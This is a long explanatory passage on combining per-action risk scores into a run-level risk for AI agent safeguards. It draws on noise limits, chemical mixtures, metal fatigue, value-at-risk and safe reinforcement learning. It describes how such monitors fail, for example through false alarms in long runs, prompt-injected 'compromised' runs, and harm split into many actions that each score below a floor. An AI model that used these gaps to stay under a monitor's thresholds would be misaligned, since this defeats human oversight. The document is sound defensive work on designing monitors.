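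In another of their examples, the items are faults in a communications network. Knowing about one or two broken circuits doesn't help an attacker much, but knowing about all of them may reveal that the network now depends on a single link, which the attacker can cut to bring the network down. The danger can rise suddenly when the collection is nearly complete, so multiplying the number of items by a fixed harm per item wouldn't describe it well either.

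Ashby and colleagues report that it is hard to get anyone to decide how many entries of an Army troop list can be kept together before the list becomes classified. The limit also depends on which entries are included, since a list of combat units reveals more about fighting strength than a list of support units. Ashby and colleagues advise deciding what the policy should protect before writing it. For the telephone book, that could be the size of the agency, the names of particular employees or the staffing of one department, and each would require a different limit on the number of entries.

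Giving every entry the classification of the whole book would let the maximum rule catch the agent that copies the book, but it would also stop staff from looking up a colleague's number. Ashby and colleagues explain that most of these policies exist because organisations need to use the individual items freely. They found no settled way to enforce such policies, and some researchers considered the policies unsound in principle. A safeguard needs to keep some count or total as well as the maximum to distinguish one lookup from five thousand.

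### False alarms in long runs

If every action has the same true risk, the maximum stays the same however long the run is. But safeguards use estimated scores, which contain errors, so a longer run gives more chances for a harmless action to get a high score by mistake.

Suppose a check wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions, as auto mode does. Under the maximum rule, one flagged action flags the whole run. If the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless run of n actions gets flagged is 1 − 0.996ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the error rate per action that would keep this chance at 5%.

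| Actions checked | Chance of at least one false alarm | Error rate per action needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9% | 0.51% |
| 50 | 18% | 0.10% |
| 200 | 55% | 0.026% |
| 500 | 87% | 0.010% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 0.005% |

A reviewer who received every flagged run would soon have too much to read. Out of 1,000 harmless runs of 200 actions each, about 550 would contain at least one false alarm. The number would be lower if many false alarms fell in the same run, as happens when an unusual project repeatedly confuses the checker.

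Graded scores have the same problem. If the scores of harmless actions are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will average about 3.5 in a run of ten actions and about 4.7 in a run of 200. A limit of 4.65 would flag 0.4% of the actions, but more than half of the 200-action runs. Comparing maximum scores can therefore make a long run look more dangerous than a short one when it only contains more noise.

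A stricter standard for flagging actions would reduce false alarms but miss more real harm, as happened when auto mode gained its second stage. The false alarm rate would have to fall another fifteenfold, from 0.4% to 0.026%, to be low enough for 200 actions.

A longer run can also help the checker by giving it more chances to catch a dangerous action. If a run contains three dangerous actions and the checker misses each one 17% of the time, it misses all three only 0.5% of the time, provided the misses are independent. The misses probably aren't independent, because a checker that misreads what the user has agreed to could easily repeat that mistake throughout a session. And if the checker catches only the third action, the first may already have destroyed something.

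How much a false alarm matters depends on how the system responds. Anthropic notes that ending the session at every false alarm would be a serious problem for long tasks. Auto mode instead blocks the single action and tells the agent why. The agent usually finds another way to continue, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a harmless session of 200 checked actions would have 0.8 wrongful blocks on average, so it would almost never reach auto mode's limit of twenty blocks.

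## Adding up exposure: the additive rule and safety engineering

Unlike the maximum rule, the additive rule gives a higher risk for a thousand leaked records than for one, because every action adds to the total. Safety engineers have long used similar sums to limit workers' exposure to noise and to predict when a metal part will crack, and their experience shows where adding works and where it fails.

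### Why expected losses add

If L₁, L₂, … Lₙ are the losses from the actions in a run, then

E[L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ] = E[L₁] + E[L₂] + … + E[Lₙ],

where E means the average over many runs. This property, called linearity of expectation, holds whether or not the losses are independent. Suppose an agent makes deletions in two different databases, and each deletion has a 2% chance of destroying data worth $50,000. Each has an expected loss of $1,000.

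| Relation between the two losses | Chance of exactly one | Chance of both | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.92% | 0.04% | $1,960 + $40 = $2,000 |
| Always occur together | 0% | 2% | $2,000 |
| Never occur together | 4% | 0% | $2,000 |

The chance of at least one loss varies from 2% to 4% depending on how the losses are related, but the expected loss is $2,000 in every case. This makes expected loss easier to use for agents, because one misunderstood instruction can cause several bad actions in the same run, and nobody knows exactly how strongly the errors are linked.

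The losses themselves do have to add. Losing both databases costs $100,000, the sum of the two separate losses. If both deletions threatened the same database, the same data could be lost only once, so the sum would be too high.

Each score also has to reflect the situation in which the agent proposes the action. Later actions depend on earlier results, and a run may last five actions or 500. If the scores are correct on average in every situation that arises, the average total score over many runs still equals the average total loss. But a scorer that ignores the history can be badly wrong, because risk can rise during a run, as Shen and colleagues found.

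### The workplace noise rule

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits noise at work with a sum. It measures noise in dBA, which are decibels adjusted for the sensitivity of the human ear. A worker may spend eight hours a day at 90 dBA, and every extra 5 dBA halves the permitted time. OSHA's *Noise Exposure Computation* gives the permitted hours at level L as

T = 8 / 2^((L − 90)/5).

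To find a worker's dose for the day, the employer divides the time spent at each level by the time permitted at that level and adds the fractions. The limit is 1. OSHA's *Occupational noise exposure*, the standard for construction work, includes this example:

| Noise level | Time exposed | Time permitted | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 dBA | ¼ hour | ½ hour | 0.5 |
| 100 dBA | ½ hour | 2 hours | 0.25 |
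| 90 dBA | 1½ hours | 8 hours | 0.1875 |
| **Total** | | | **0.94** |

The day is within the limit. One more hour at 90 dBA would add 0.125 and take the total to 1.06, which is over the limit. The maximum rule would give 0.5 in both cases.

Decibels are logarithmic, so the employer has to convert noise levels to fractions before adding them, and OSHA warns in its technical manual against adding decibels directly. A team likewise has to convert severity grades for agents' actions to expected losses before adding them.

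The conversion can matter a great deal. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency, recommends a stricter limit of eight hours at 85 dBA, with the allowed time halving for each 3 dBA increase. AIHA's *Allowable Exposure Time* lists OSHA's and NIOSH's limits side by side. Both agencies add up exposures, but the day in OSHA's example scores 0.94 under OSHA's limits and about 12.7 under NIOSH's, more than 13 times as much. The quarter of an hour at 110 dBA accounts for about 10 of the NIOSH total. Sound energy doubles with each 3-decibel increase, which favours NIOSH's figure, but OSHA chose 5 decibels to allow for the parts of the day when workers are away from the noise.

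OSHA's rule also limits how loud the noise can be at any moment. Sudden noises such as hammer blows should not exceed a peak of 140 decibels, however quiet the rest of the day is. Continuous noise is limited to 115 dBA, for up to 15 minutes. Three minutes at 120 dBA would use only 40% of a day's allowance under the formula, but OSHA doesn't permit that exposure.

For the same reason, an agent's risk total needs a separate cap on the loss any single action could cause. Suppose a team allows each run $1,000 of expected loss. An action with a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $50 million loss adds only $500, so the agent could take it and stay within the allowance. If the company couldn't survive a $50 million loss, it should block the action whatever the total.

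The noise rule also has a floor. Noise below 90 dBA doesn't count towards the exposure limit, so a worker could spend a 12-hour shift at 89 dBA and have a dose of zero. Without the floor, the formula would give a dose of 1.3.

The general industry rule in eCFR's *Occupational noise exposure* partly makes up for this with a second calculation, which counts noise from 80 decibels upwards. Employers have to provide hearing tests, training and hearing protectors once this second dose reaches 0.5. Eight hours at 89 dBA therefore counts as zero towards the exposure limit but 0.87 towards the hearing programme. A safeguard for agents could likewise count only riskier actions when deciding whether to stop a run, and include less risky ones when deciding whether to send it to a reviewer.

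### Chemicals that act together

Toxicologists have tested additive rules by mixing chemicals and measuring the effect. They mainly compare two methods. *Additivity and Interactions in Ecotoxicity of Pollutant Mixtures* (Rodea-Palomares, González-Pleiter and colleagues, 2015) describes both in detail.

**Dose addition** treats each chemical as a stronger or weaker version of the others. If Dᵢ is the dose of chemical i that produces a given effect alone, then a mixture with doses d₁, d₂, … dₙ produces that effect when

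d₁/D₁ + d₂/D₂ + … + dₙ/Dₙ = 1.

This has the same form as the noise rule. Toxicologists expect it to work for chemicals that act on the body in the same way.

**Independent action** combines the chemicals' effects instead of their doses. If the chemicals alone would produce effects e₁, e₂, … eₙ, each as a fraction of the maximum, the predicted effect of the mixture is 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ). This is the probabilistic rule, and toxicologists expect it to work for chemicals that act in different ways.

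An experiment on fish shows that the two methods can give very different answers. Brian, Harris and colleagues (2005) exposed fathead minnows for two weeks to five chemicals that act like the hormone oestrogen (*Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture*). They then measured vitellogenin, an egg-yolk protein that females normally make but that males also make when exposed to oestrogen. They scaled the males' response from 0% for untreated fish to 100% for fish given a strong dose of a synthetic oestrogen.

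Brian and colleagues tested each chemical alone to find the dose that gave a 50% response. They then exposed fish to one-fifth of that dose of each chemical, separately and in combination. No chemical alone produced a response significantly different from that of untreated fish, but the mixture of all five produced a response of more than 50%.

| Method | Predicted response to the mixture |
|---|---|
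| Largest single response | 8% |
| Independent action | 20% |
| Sum of the single responses | 21% |
| Dose addition | 50% |

Brian and colleagues tested only dose addition, which predicts 50% because five fifths make one full dose. The other three figures follow from the curves they fitted to the results for each chemical.

Adding the responses did almost as badly as independent action, so dose addition worked because it added the right quantity, the dose. All five chemicals act through the same receptor, and the response rises slowly at low doses and then steeply. Nonylphenol, for example, produces only a 0.3% response at a fifth of the dose that produces a 50% response. Converting each dose to a response before adding therefore loses most of the information about how close the fish is to the steep part of the curve.

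Agents can cause the same kind of harm. Suppose a database can handle 100 extra connections, and an agent starts five jobs that each open 25. Each job alone would do no damage, so a scorer that rates them separately could score all five near zero. The safeguard should add up the connections and then work out the harm from the total of 125.

The comparison at one-fifth doses was small, with about four male fish per treatment, so it couldn't rule out weak effects from the single chemicals. The fitted curves imply responses of 0.3% to 8%. Brian and colleagues' other mixture experiment supports dose addition more strongly. They tested six dilutions of the mixture and repeated the whole series, and the prediction stayed within the 95% confidence limits of the observed response throughout. According to the review *Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals*, two later studies of such mixtures also found that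 dose addition predicted vitellogenin well, but other effects of these chemicals were far more complex.

Independent action is sometimes a better method than dose addition. Rodea-Palomares and colleagues describe two experiments on algae that mixed chemicals at doses with no observed effect alone. Dose addition accurately predicted the toxicity of 18 weedkillers that act in the same way, while independent action did so for 11 chemicals that act in different ways. Even the second mixture was more toxic than any of its ingredients. Independent action could predict this only because the researchers entered small effects estimated from the response curves instead of zeros, which would have given a prediction of zero.

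This matters for a long-running disagreement about mixtures of low doses. *EDCs Mixtures* describes a 2011 assessment by ECETOC, a European toxicology centre, which concluded that independent action was the main principle at doses around or below the level of no observed effect. If those doses had no effect at all, their mixture would be harmless under independent action. But an experiment can miss a small effect, and many missed effects can add up to a large one. Similarly, a safeguard that rounds an action's 0.3% risk down to zero will calculate zero risk for a run of 200 such actions, even though the expected number of harms is 0.6.

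Across many mixtures, Rodea-Palomares and colleagues found that both methods usually come within a factor of two of the measured toxicity. However, chemicals sometimes strengthen each other's effects, which the review reports in about 5% of the pesticide mixtures tested and 26% of the biocide mixtures. Chemicals can also weaken each other's effects. *Investigation of the Synergistic Toxicity of Binary Mixtures of Pesticides and Pharmaceuticals*, a Korean study of bacteria, found that 48% of 43 results for pairs of chemicals were within a factor of two of the additive prediction, 40% were less toxic than that range and 12% were more toxic.

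Regulators need a rule for the many chemical mixtures that nobody has tested. *Guidance on harmonised methodologies for human health, animal health and ecological risk* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority, makes dose addition the default. Rodea-Palomares and colleagues report that independent action consistently predicted less toxicity, so dose addition is the more cautious choice. Dose addition still underestimates the danger when chemicals strengthen each other's effects.

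### Metal fatigue and the order of loads

A metal part can break after many loads that are each too small to break it. Engineers call this fatigue, and they often predict it with Miner's rule. If a part would survive Nᵢ cycles at stress level i and has gone through nᵢ of them, its damage is

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + … + nᵣ/Nᵣ,

and the rule predicts failure when D reaches 1. For example, one steel lasts 50,000 cycles at a high stress and 500,000 at a lower one. After 25,000 cycles at the high stress, half its life should remain, which is 250,000 cycles at the lower stress.

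In a test reported by Gao, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *A Modified Nonlinear Damage Accumulation Model for Fatigue Life Prediction*, the steel lasted only 168,300 more cycles. The sum at failure was therefore 0.84. When the lower stress came first, the steel lasted longer than predicted:

| Order of stresses | Fraction used in first stage | Fraction used in second stage | Sum at failure |
|---|---|---|---|
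| High, then low | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| High, then low | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| High, then low | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Low, then high | 0.25 | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Low, then high | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| Low, then high | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.62 |

Miner's rule predicts 1 in every row, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. *A Low-Cycle Fatigue Life Prediction Method for a Drive Shaft* gives the usual explanation for why order matters, which is that a high load speeds up the damage from the lower loads that follow. Starting with a low load slows crack growth, so the later high loads do less damage.

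Yang and Huo (2025), in *A Multi-Level Nonlinear Cumulative Fatigue Damage Life Prediction Model*, report similar results for longer sequences. The sums at failure were 1.14 to 1.19 in three tests with rising loads and 0.62 in one test with falling loads. But a second steel in Gao and colleagues' study showed no clear pattern, with sums of 0.91 to 1.03 for falling loads and 0.86 to 1.23 for rising loads.

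Part of the variation is chance. *A new fatigue damage model for pavement concrete beams* reports tests on five beams that went through the same falling sequence of three loads. Their sums at failure ranged from 0.51 to 1.04 and averaged 0.74. For five beams with rising loads, the sums ranged from 0.91 to 1.44 and averaged 1.16. Order clearly affected the averages, but the sums varied at least as much between beams given the same treatment.

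Order can also have the opposite effect. *Effect of load sequence interaction on bond-wire lifetime due to power cycling* studied the thin wires that connect chips in power electronics. In one test, the wires went from a mild temperature cycle to a harsher one. Miner's rule predicted that they would reach the set level of wear after 30% of a normal lifetime in the second stage, but they reached it after about 17%. So no single correction for order would work for both these wires and the steel.

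Small loads can extend damage that larger loads have already started in a metal part. Engineers traditionally ignore stresses below the metal's fatigue limit, the level that a sound part can supposedly withstand indefinitely. *Study on Damage Accumulation and Life Prediction with Loads below Fatigue Limit* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2018) found that ignoring all such loads predicted too long a life. A model that counted all of them predicted too short a life, by 21.5% for a vehicle's half shaft and 14.9% for a rear axle.

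Zhang and colleagues reduced the errors to 2.5% and 4.1% by ignoring the smallest loads and giving partial weight to those just below the limit, which can also strengthen the metal. The right floor therefore depends on the state of the part. A floor for agents has the same weakness. Sending a file to an outside address is usually minor, but it could be serious if the agent has just copied passwords into that file.

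Engineers still use Miner's rule widely. According to *Durability analysis of rotary direct drive electro-hydraulic pressure servo valve*, practical projects usually avoid the nonlinear alternatives because they have complicated formulas and many parameters. Setting the limit below 1 is a simple way to allow for the rule's errors. In the steel and concrete tests described here, a limit of 0.5 would have retired every specimen before it broke. But the steel that reached 1.62 would have been retired with more than two-thirds of its life left.

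### Harms that level off

Adding overstates the risk when several actions threaten the same thing. Suppose each action in a run has an independent 2% chance of destroying the same $50,000 database, which has no backup. Under the additive rule, each action adds $1,000 to the expected loss.

| Actions | Sum of the separate expected losses | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
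| 10 | $10,000 | $9,150 |
| 50 | $50,000 | $31,800 |
| 100 | $100,000 | $43,400 |

After 100 actions, the sum is twice the value of the database. The error is small at first because few runs have already lost the database, so adding often works well enough for short runs or very small risks.

A safeguard can correct the error by adding to the total only the further loss each action could cause. Once the agent has destroyed the database, later actions that threaten it add nothing. The total is then correct on average over many runs. If the safeguard can't detect whether the damage has happened, it can at least cap the total for each database at the database's value.

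For other harms, the sum underestimates the total. The classified telephone book that Ashby and colleagues describe is more sensitive than its separate entries, and the mixture in the fish experiment had more than twice the summed effect of its separate ingredients. A developer should therefore work out how the total harm grows before adding up the harms of single actions.

### Long harmless runs

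Even when losses do add, a long run of harmless actions can build up a high score, because scorers rarely give an action exactly zero. If a scorer assigns $1 to each read of a harmless file, a run that reads 500 files totals $500, the same as a single action with a 1% chance of a $50,000 loss. A limit of $400 would stop the harmless run before it finished.

Random errors are less of a problem for a sum than for a maximum, because high and low errors partly cancel. Suppose the scores for these file reads are $1 too high on average and also have independent random errors with a standard deviation of $5. Over 500 actions, the random errors give the total a standard deviation of about $112, because it grows with the square root of the number of actions. The consistent $1 error grows in proportion to the number of actions and reaches $500. Anthropic's researchers found that most agent actions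 were low-risk, so a sum over a long run depends heavily on the accuracy of the lowest scores.

The lowest scores are the hardest to check. If the only possible loss is $50,000, an action with an expected loss of $1 has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing it. A team that watched 50,000 independent actions with that risk would still have a 37% chance of seeing no loss.

A floor avoids many of these false alarms. If the safeguard ignored every score below $2, the 500 file reads would total zero. But 500 actions that each carried a real expected loss of $1.90 would also total zero, although together they would lose $950 on average. The floor is safest for types of action that the team has good reason to consider harmless, such as reading public documentation. Applying it to every low score is riskier, because an agent could take any number of actions below the floor without adding to the total.

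A high total can be correct. If each of the 500 actions carries an expected loss of $1, the run has the same $500 expected loss as the one dangerous action. The team may still prefer the long run because it gets more work done for the same risk, which is a reason to compare the risk with the value of the work.

### Why value-at-risk doesn't add

Adding up the values-at-risk of single actions doesn't give the value-at-risk of the run. At the 95% level, value-at-risk is the smallest amount that the loss has at most a 5% chance of exceeding.

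Take two independent actions, each with a 4% chance of a loss of 100. Either action alone has a 96% chance of causing no loss, so its 95% value-at-risk is 0. For the two together, the chances are:

| Total loss | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16% |
| 100 | 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 7.68% |
| 200 | 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% |

The total loss has a 7.84% chance of exceeding 0, which is more than 5%, and a 0.16% chance of exceeding 100. The value-at-risk of the pair is therefore 100, although the separate values-at-risk add up to 0. The expected losses do add up, since each action's is 4 and the pair's is 8.

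The gap can grow with the length of the run. Ten such actions have a 5.8% chance of causing at least two losses, so their combined value-at-risk is 200. A safeguard that calculated the value-at-risk of each action would get 0 every time, so a limit on the sum of those values would never stop the run.

With slightly different numbers, the sum is too high. If each of two independent actions has a 6% chance of a loss of 100, each has a value-at-risk of 100, and the sum is 200. But both losses occur only 0.36% of the time, so the pair's value-at-risk is 100. The sum of separate values-at-risk is therefore neither a reliable estimate nor a reliable upper limit.

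Conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, is easier to use. If one action has a 4% chance of losing 100, the worst 5% of cases include that 4% and another 1% with no loss, so the average is 80. Adding the figures for two such actions gives 160, while the correct figure is about 103 if the actions are independent. The sum is too high here, but it can never be too low, even if the losses are linked. A team could therefore add conditional values-at-risk to get a cautious upper limit on the average loss in the worst 5% of runs, provided a run's total loss is the sum of the losses from its actions.

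To get the value-at-risk, the team has to estimate the distribution of total losses for whole runs. It could simulate many runs, add up the losses within each one, and find the total that only 5% of the runs exceed. Adding is correct within each run because those figures are the losses that occurred. The team should take the percentile only after it has the totals.

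## Combining probabilities and handling dependence

Expected losses add up whether or not an agent's mistakes are linked, but the chance that a run causes any harm depends on how they are linked. This chance matters most for harms that do nearly all their damage the first time, such as publishing a signing key. The probabilistic rule gives the exact chance if the actions are independent. Otherwise, the chance lies between the largest single-action probability and the sum of the probabilities.

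### Limits that need no independence

Let pᵢ be the chance that action i causes harm. Any run in which action i causes harm has at least one harm, so the chance of at least one harm can't be lower than any single pᵢ. It can't be higher than the sum either, because the sum counts every harmful run at least once. Therefore

max pᵢ ≤ P(at least one harm) ≤ min(1, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ).

The upper limit is the union bound, which Shabadi and Alur's algorithm also uses.

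To get an exact figure, let λᵢ be the chance that action i causes harm given that no earlier action has. A run stays harmless only if it passes every action in turn, so

P(at least one harm) = 1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ).

This formula always holds. If the actions are independent, earlier results reveal nothing about the next action, so each λᵢ equals pᵢ and the formula becomes the probabilistic rule (toxicologists' "independent action"). Its result always lies between the two limits. For 1,000 actions that each have a 0.001 chance of harm, the possibilities are:

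| How the harms are related | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|
| All occur in the same runs | 0.001 |
| Independent | 0.632 |
| Never two in the same run | 1 |

The last row describes an agent that makes exactly one harmful mistake in every run, at an unpredictable point.

A range from 0.001 to 1 is too wide to guide a decision, so a developer with long runs has to learn something about how the harms are related. In a run of ten such actions, the probabilities add up to 0.01, so the chance of any harm is at most 1%, however the harms are related. A developer who accepts a 5% risk doesn't need to study the dependence for a run this short.

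### When a few runs carry all the risk

Suppose 2% of runs are compromised, perhaps because the agent has read a web page containing an attacker's instructions. In those runs, each action has an independent 5% chance of causing harm, and in all other runs, actions are harmless. Across all runs, an action's chance of causing harm is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, as in the table above. But 98% of runs can't cause harm, however long they last.

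| Actions | Chance of any harm if actions were independent | Actual chance of any harm | Expected number of harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.0% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 2.0% | 1 |

The expected number of harms is the same in both cases, but the harms are spread across different numbers of runs. With independent actions, 632 of every 1,000 long runs would cause harm, with an average of 1.6 harms each. With compromised runs, only 20 would, with an average of 50 each. A company that pays for each leaked record would expect the same bill in both cases, but a hospital that has to report every run with a leak would file 632 reports with independent actions and 20 with compromised runs.

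A developer can't tell the two cases apart by checking the scores of single actions, because a scorer that gives every action 0.001 is perfectly calibrated in both. The correlation between harms in any two actions is only about 0.05, even though the risk of the whole run falls from 63% to 2%. The developer has to look at whole runs to see whether the harms cluster.

The chance of harm also changes as a run goes on. After 100 harmless actions, the run is probably not compromised, and the risk of the next action has fallen from one in a thousand to about six in a million. Using these falling risks in the exact formula gives the correct 2%. After a single harm, the risk of the next action rises to 5%. A safeguard that detected the first harm and stopped the run would reduce the expected number of harms from 1 to 0.02. If the actions were independent, it would only reduce it to 0.63.

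The example assumes that uncompromised runs carry no risk, and the result is sensitive to that assumption. If each action in an uncompromised run had a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of any harm over 1,000 actions would be about 11%. A shared cause can also affect many agents at once, which matters when setting a limit for a whole fleet.

### Adding failure bounds in a program

Computer scientists use the union bound to prove that programs with random steps rarely fail. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, built a formal system for such proofs. Each statement has the form

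⊢_β c : Φ ⟹ Ψ,

which means that if condition Φ holds before program c runs, condition Ψ holds afterwards, except with probability at most β.

Under the sequence rule, failure bounds add. If one command has a bound of 1% and the next has a bound of 2%, the two together have a bound of 3%, provided the first command establishes the condition that the second needs. A loop that runs at most k times, with a bound of β each time, has a bound of kβ.

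If a program chooses between a command with a bound of 1% and one with a bound of 3%, the bound for the choice is 3%, because only one of them will run. The logic therefore adds bounds over steps and takes the maximum over alternatives. By contrast, the join in an effect system treats steps and alternatives the same way.

Barthe and colleagues' rules also cover programs whose next input comes from an adversary who has seen the earlier outputs. An agent that reads an attacker's web pages is in a similar position. The rules still work because each β has to hold in every state that satisfies the starting condition, not just on average. In the compromised-run example, the average risk of each action is 0.001, but that isn't a valid bound once the run is compromised, because the risk is then 5%.

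A good choice of conditions can make the bound much tighter. For example, the starting condition for every action can be "the run is not compromised." That condition fails with probability 0.02, and while it holds, each action has a failure bound of zero. The total is 0.02 + 1,000 × 0 = 0.02, which is almost exactly the true risk. Adding the actions' average risks instead gives 1. When harms have a common cause, it is better to count the cause once than to count it for every action it affects.

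The union bound doesn't always weaken a guarantee much. Barthe and colleagues analyze an algorithm that picks the best option from a list after adding random noise to each score to protect private data. To keep the total chance of failure at β, they allow each of the n options a failure chance of β/n. If none of them fails, the chosen option's true score is less than (4/ε) log(n/β) below the best, where a smaller ε means more noise. If β is 5%, going from 10 options to 1,000 creates 100 times as many chances to fail but less than doubles this margin.

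The algorithm can meet a stricter allowance by slightly widening its margin, because very large noise is extremely rare. A check on an agent's actions may have no such margin to adjust.

### Keeping a robot out of unsafe states

Control engineers often want to limit the chance that a robot ever enters an unsafe state during a run, for example by hitting a wall. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a joint chance constraint. If sₜ is the robot's state at time t, the requirement is

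P(at least one of s₀, s₁, … s_T is unsafe) ≤ δ.

Reinforcement learning trains a robot's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, by trial and error. A joint chance constraint requires the chance of at least one unsafe time step to stay below a limit δ. Wachi and colleagues report that it is hard to train a policy directly under this constraint, so most researchers use approximations or extra assumptions. One approach limits the expected number of unsafe time steps instead. By the union bound, this number is never lower than the chance of at least one unsafe step, so keeping it below δ also satisfies the joint constraint.

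Limiting the expected number of harms instead of the probability of any harm is safer but can be far too strict. A robot stuck in an unsafe area for 40 time steps adds 40 to the count, although it entered the area only once. In the compromised-run example, a 1,000-action run has a 2% chance of any harm and would meet a limit of 5%, but its expected number of harms is 1, which is 20 times the limit.

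Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, put an upper limit on what this strictness costs. For an idealised class of policies, the best reward under the original constraint exceeds the best reward under the additive one by at most

λ* × δ × T/(T + 1),

where λ* measures how much reward the robot could gain from a slightly looser additive limit. The loss is therefore small when safety is easy to achieve. It can be larger when every bit of extra safety costs a lot of performance.

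An additive limit protects the whole run only if it is tight enough. Guaranteeing at most a 5% chance of any violation over 1,000 time steps requires that at least 99.995% of steps be safe on average. Requiring only 95% of steps to be safe would allow 50 violations in every run. Chen and colleagues warn that limits on expected violations can permit some violation in every run, which would be unacceptable if a violation meant a car hitting a pedestrian.

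The additive limit also has to count late steps in full. Reinforcement learning often discounts the future by multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how much this weakens the guarantee. For 1,000 steps and a limit of 5%, a γ of 0.999 guarantees only that the risk is at most 8.6%, and a γ of 0.99 gives no useful guarantee.

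Mestres and colleagues still found that discounting worked better in their experiments, which included a humanoid robot and a small drone. Their formula also shows how much to tighten the additive limit to restore the original guarantee. An agent safeguard that gives later actions less weight would need a similar correction.

### Multiplying an agent's confidence

Instead of a probability of harm, a developer may have an agent's stated confidence that each step is correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* explains why multiplying these confidences can give the wrong probability that the whole run is correct, even if each confidence is calibrated.

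Suppose an agent takes two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. A confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each step, and multiplying the two confidences gives 25%. But the probability that both steps succeed is 50% if they both succeed when the same coin lands heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

The survey separates two sources of error. Let C be the product of the stated confidences, P the product of the steps' actual success rates, and R the actual chance that every step succeeds. Then

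C − R = (C − P) − (R − P).

The first bracket is the error from misstated confidence. Overconfidence makes it positive, so the run looks more reliable than it is. The second bracket is the effect of dependence. If successes tend to occur together, R is higher than P, and multiplying the success rates makes the run look less reliable than it is, which partly cancels the error from overconfidence.

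The researchers measured both on chains of four questions, using the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For 150 chains of maths questions in a shared conversation, the results were:

| Estimate | Chance that all four answers are correct |
|---|---|
| Product of stated confidences | 0.840 |
| Product of actual success rates | 0.372 |
| Observed | 0.420 |

Overconfidence raised the estimate by 0.468, while dependence offset only 0.048 of that. A developer who corrected for dependence alone would have removed this offset and made the estimate worse. The model's stated confidence was 90% to 98% across the experiments, but it answered only 73% to 79% of the questions correctly.

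A simple model trained on complete chains did much better, although it didn't model dependence. It used summaries of the confidences, such as their mean and minimum. For maths questions in separate conversations, it cut the calibration error of the whole-chain estimate from 0.528 to 0.039.

These chains provide little evidence about dependence in real agents, because the questions were unrelated and no answer was needed for the next question. Only one of the four test conditions showed a clear correlation between errors, and even that result was marginal. Another experiment in the survey used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which each action changes what the agent can do next. The model Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps. A step counted as correct if it didn't lengthen the remaining route to the goal, which an expert planner calculated.

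| Steps | Product of actual success rates | Observed chance that every step was correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.490 | 0.622 |
| 50 | 0.139 | 0.274 |

Dependence had a much larger effect here. By step 50, the product implied an 86% chance of at least one wrong step, while the observed rate was 73%. Unlike in the question chains, the agent's stated confidence in its steps was also too low throughout, so multiplying the stated confidences would have overstated the risk even more. A correction that works for one agent and task could increase the error for another.

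The measured dependence also varied with the definition of a correct step. The correlation between a step succeeding and all earlier steps having succeeded was 0.035 under the lenient definition in the table, but 0.395 when a step had to make progress towards the goal. With a second model, the lenient definition showed no clear correlation, but stricter ones did. A developer who cares about leaked records should therefore measure how leaks cluster, since ordinary mistakes may cluster differently.

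In principle, the exact formula handles dependence by using each step's chance of failure given that no earlier step failed. But that chance may be hard to estimate for late steps, because few runs may get that far without a failure. If each step has a 2% chance of failure, only about 135 of 1,000 test runs will reach the hundredth step without one. The survey suggests that a developer with enough labelled runs may do better by fitting a model to the outcomes of whole runs.

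### Scores that approach 1

The probabilistic rule can also give most long runs a score close to 100%, so a reviewer can't easily tell which ones deserve attention. For example, if a scorer gives each harmless action a 0.5% chance of harm, a run of 1,000 harmless actions scores 99.3%.

*Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) describes this problem for agent skills. Its method scores how much each edit to a skill file increases an agent's tendency to seek sensitive data. The paper suggests adding up the scores of successive edits and converting the total into a probability pᵢ that the skill causes a violation. The agent's overall risk is then 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where ∏ means the product over all its skills. This risk approaches 1 as the agent gains skills, even if each skill's risk is low.

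Their alternative weights each skill by how often the agent uses it. If the agent uses skill i nᵢ times and makes N uses in total, the score is

R = 1 − (∏(1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ)^(1/N).

R is a kind of average risk per use. If every skill has a 2% risk, R is 2% whether the agent has 20 skills or 200. The unweighted formula gives 33% for 20 skills and 98% for 200.

The average makes agents easier to compare, but it no longer measures the chance of a violation over a period of use. An agent that uses a skill with a 2% risk ten times gets the same score as one that uses it 1,000 times. A dangerous skill can also have little effect on the average if it is rarely used. Suppose an agent uses skills 1,000 times, and one use has a 50% chance of causing a violation while the rest are harmless. The weighted score is 0.07%, although the chance of a violation is 50%.

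A developer can recover the 50% by calculating 1 − (1 − R)^N, so publishing the number of uses alongside the average would supply the missing information. Leshin and colleagues present both formulas as initial heuristics and don't test them.

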